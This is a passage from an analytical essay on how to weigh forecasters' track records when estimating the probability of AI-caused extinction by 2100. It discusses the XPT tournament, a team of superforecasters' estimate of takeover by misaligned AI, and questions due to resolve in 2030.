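No such war has happened, so the specialists have the better scores. But their skill is no guide to the next 75 years, because they and the generalists gave almost the same answers for the longer periods. Giving the specialists all the weight would lower the 100-year average only from about 41% to 40%. The XPT's early-accuracy scores are uninformative about 2100 for the same reason.

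A single event could also have reversed the ranking. If a nuclear war had begun between 1997 and 2007, the specialists' Brier score would have been 0.85 and the generalists' 0.73, so the specialists would look like the worse forecasters. Whoever gives the lower probability scores better each year until the event happens. Tetlock and colleagues also ask whether top forecasters might be suited to ordinary times and more likely to err when conditions change suddenly. If so, the fraction of skill that carries over could be negative, and weighting by skill would move the pooled forecast in the wrong direction.

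### What a track record is worth

Defenders of measured skill accept most of these limits. Tetlock and colleagues reply that ignoring the best forecasters entirely requires certainty that something has made their past performance completely uninformative, and that people who are that certain tend to forecast badly. This is a good argument for giving track records some weight, but not for giving them a large weight. If a quarter of the skilled forecasters' advantage carries over to 2100, weighting by reciprocal scores lowers the pooled forecast only to about 0.9%.

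In their 2022 proposal, Tetlock and his co-authors also see a more modest use for forecasting skill. They think the most useful people are likely to be those who quickly revise short-range forecasts as evidence arrives, and that improving forecasts only one to five years ahead would still be very valuable. On this view, a good forecaster's updated warning in 2029 would be more useful than the same person's 2022 estimate for 2100.

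Skeptics doubt that long-range answers are forecasts at all. *The promises and pitfalls of long term forecasting* compares the long-range answers in one tournament to an opinion poll, and argues that the number of uncertain steps grows too quickly for anyone to control. If a forecast of extinction is the product of six probabilities, two people who differ by a factor of 1.4 on each, always in the same direction, end up about eightfold apart, which is roughly the gap in the XPT. Detecting a 1.4-fold difference in a single probability would take many resolved questions, and most of these steps have none.

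But outcomes in slow-moving systems don't always depend on a long chain of accidents. The proliferation specialists forecast well 25 years ahead by asking a few simple questions, such as whether a state had an active weapons program and felt threatened. One of them wrote in 1997 that India and Pakistan were close to declaring themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea, which tested a weapon nine years later, was five to ten years away.

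That success is the best argument for giving topic knowledge more weight. It also counts against the suspicion that experts exaggerate the dangers they study, since the specialists overestimated proliferation less than the generalists did. If AI experts had the same relative advantage, and an analyst weighted the two groups in inverse proportion to their Brier scores, the reference pool would rise from 1.07% to 1.4%. Using the scores from the border questions would instead lower it from 1.07% to 1.05%.

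Tetlock and colleagues think proliferation may have been easier to forecast than border changes because nuclear engineering rests on firmer principles than the politics of secession. AI experts understand how engineers train current systems, but theories of how a far more capable system would behave are much less settled, so forecasting AI extinction may be more like forecasting border changes. The 1.4% figure also depends on the assumption that expertise on whether countries will acquire a weapon resembles expertise on whether a technology will kill everyone.

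### When nobody can check the answer

Forecasters may also become less careful when no outcome can prove them wrong. Karger and colleagues use this to explain why strong proponents of AI risk were extreme only in their long-range forecasts. If this is right, a good score on forecasts for 2025 is weak evidence that a person was careful in forecasting 2100.

Real disagreement about the distant future would produce the same pattern. Suppose two forecasters agree that there is a 2% chance of extremely powerful AI by 2030 and an 80% chance by 2100, but one thinks such AI would have a 25% chance of causing extinction and the other thinks 0.5%. Their extinction forecasts would be 0.5% and 0.01% for 2030, which both look moderate, and 20% and 0.4% for 2100. The gap grows from half a percentage point to almost 20 points, even though neither forecaster was less careful about 2100.

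Their forecasts differ by a factor of 50 at both dates. If having to wait longer for feedback made people exaggerate, one might expect the gap to be wider for later dates, but between the XPT groups it shrank from a factor of 200 for extinction by 2030 to about eight by 2100. This is only weak evidence against the feedback explanation, because the figures are group medians, not the forecasts of the strongest proponents, and because even an extinction forecast for 2030 carried little risk of embarrassment.

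The 1997 forecasts of nuclear war are a useful comparison. People who considered nuclear deterrence fragile gave higher probabilities of war, and this correlation rose with the forecast horizon, from 0.55 at 10 years to 0.68 at 25, 0.72 at 50 and 0.77 at 100. General outlook apparently mattered more for distant dates. Fear of public embarrassment probably doesn't explain this pattern, because the researchers had promised participants anonymity. A simpler explanation is that people have less specific evidence about distant dates and rely more on their general theories.

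To help separate the explanations, an organizer could tell a random half of the forecasters that they would have to defend their 2100 estimates publicly, under their own names, before a panel with mixed views. If these forecasters gave less extreme answers than the others, accountability would be part of the explanation. Without such a test, the XPT pattern is too ambiguous to justify giving strong proponents less weight.

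### Samotsvety's higher estimate

Samotsvety, a successful forecasting team, is more worried about AI than the typical superforecaster. It put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25%, assuming no other catastrophe came before sufficiently advanced AI. The XPT superforecasters gave a median forecast of 2.13% for an AI catastrophe by 2100 in which more than 10% of humanity dies.

The two figures measure different things. Humanity could survive a takeover, a catastrophe could happen without one, and Samotsvety's number is conditional on some other disasters not happening. Still, the different definitions seem unlikely to explain the whole twelvefold gap.

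The comparison is weak evidence for higher estimates because Samotsvety's forecast came from only 13 people, who work together. If each pair's errors had a correlation of 0.5, the 13 would provide about as much information as two independent forecasters.

The weight given to Samotsvety should therefore depend largely on how independent one judges the forecasts to be. If one ignores the differences in definition, pooling 13 forecasts of 25% with 88 of 2.13% in log-odds gives 3.0%, and weighting the two groups equally gives 7.8%. Samotsvety's members may have spent longer on the question and know more about the technology, while the XPT had more forecasters and paid them for reciprocal accuracy. Both groups earned their reputations on short-range questions, so there is the same doubt about whether their skill carries over to forecasts for 2100.

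### What the 2030 questions can test

The next XPT questions resolve in 2030, eight years after the tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute wants to know whether people who did well on questions resolved by 2025 also do well over five to eight years, and whether the best medium-range forecasters have different views on existential risk. The participants have already recorded their forecasts, so they can't change them to suit later events, and those who have lost interest will still be scored.

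A study of 169 people should detect a strong link between the two skills but could miss a weaker one. If the 2025 and 2030 scores each have a reliability of 0.5, a true correlation of 0.6 would appear as 0.3, which the study would detect about 98% of the time. A true correlation of 0.3 would appear as 0.15, which it would detect about half the time.

However, repeated subjects would exaggerate how much accuracy persists. The cost of green hydrogen and the amount of carbon captured from the air appear in both sets of questions, and someone who expected too much progress by 2024 will probably be wrong about 2030 for the same reason. A fairer test would compare forecasters' accuracy on the questions that resolved by 2025 with their accuracy on 2030 questions about different subjects.

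The 2030 questions also focus less on AI benchmarks and more on the effects of AI. They cover the date of the first publicly known advanced AI, American spending on computer research, the share of people in wealthy countries who are in the workforce, and software's share of the American economy. These are closer to the early-warning indicators that Tetlock and his co-authors recommend, which should correlate strongly with the long-run outcome and weakly with one another. Other questions cover public health emergencies and the use of nuclear weapons, so they could show who judges serious but less extreme dangers well.

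The question of whether Nick Bostrom would affirm that artificial general intelligence exists was still open when FRI published its 2025 results. The superforecasters had given this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. If the groups were weighted by this question alone, a "yes" would raise the pooled forecast for AI extinction from 1.07% to about 2.4%, and a "no" would lower it to 1.03%. The answer also depends on Bostrom's standards and his willingness to make a statement, so a surprising result would not reflect AI progress alone.

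None of these outcomes can directly test a forecast of extinction. If humanity survives through 2030, that will favor the superforecasters' 0.0001% over the experts' 0.02% by a factor of only 1.0002. Evidence favoring the superforecasters by ten to one would require more than 11,000 independent cases like this, and we can observe only one human history.
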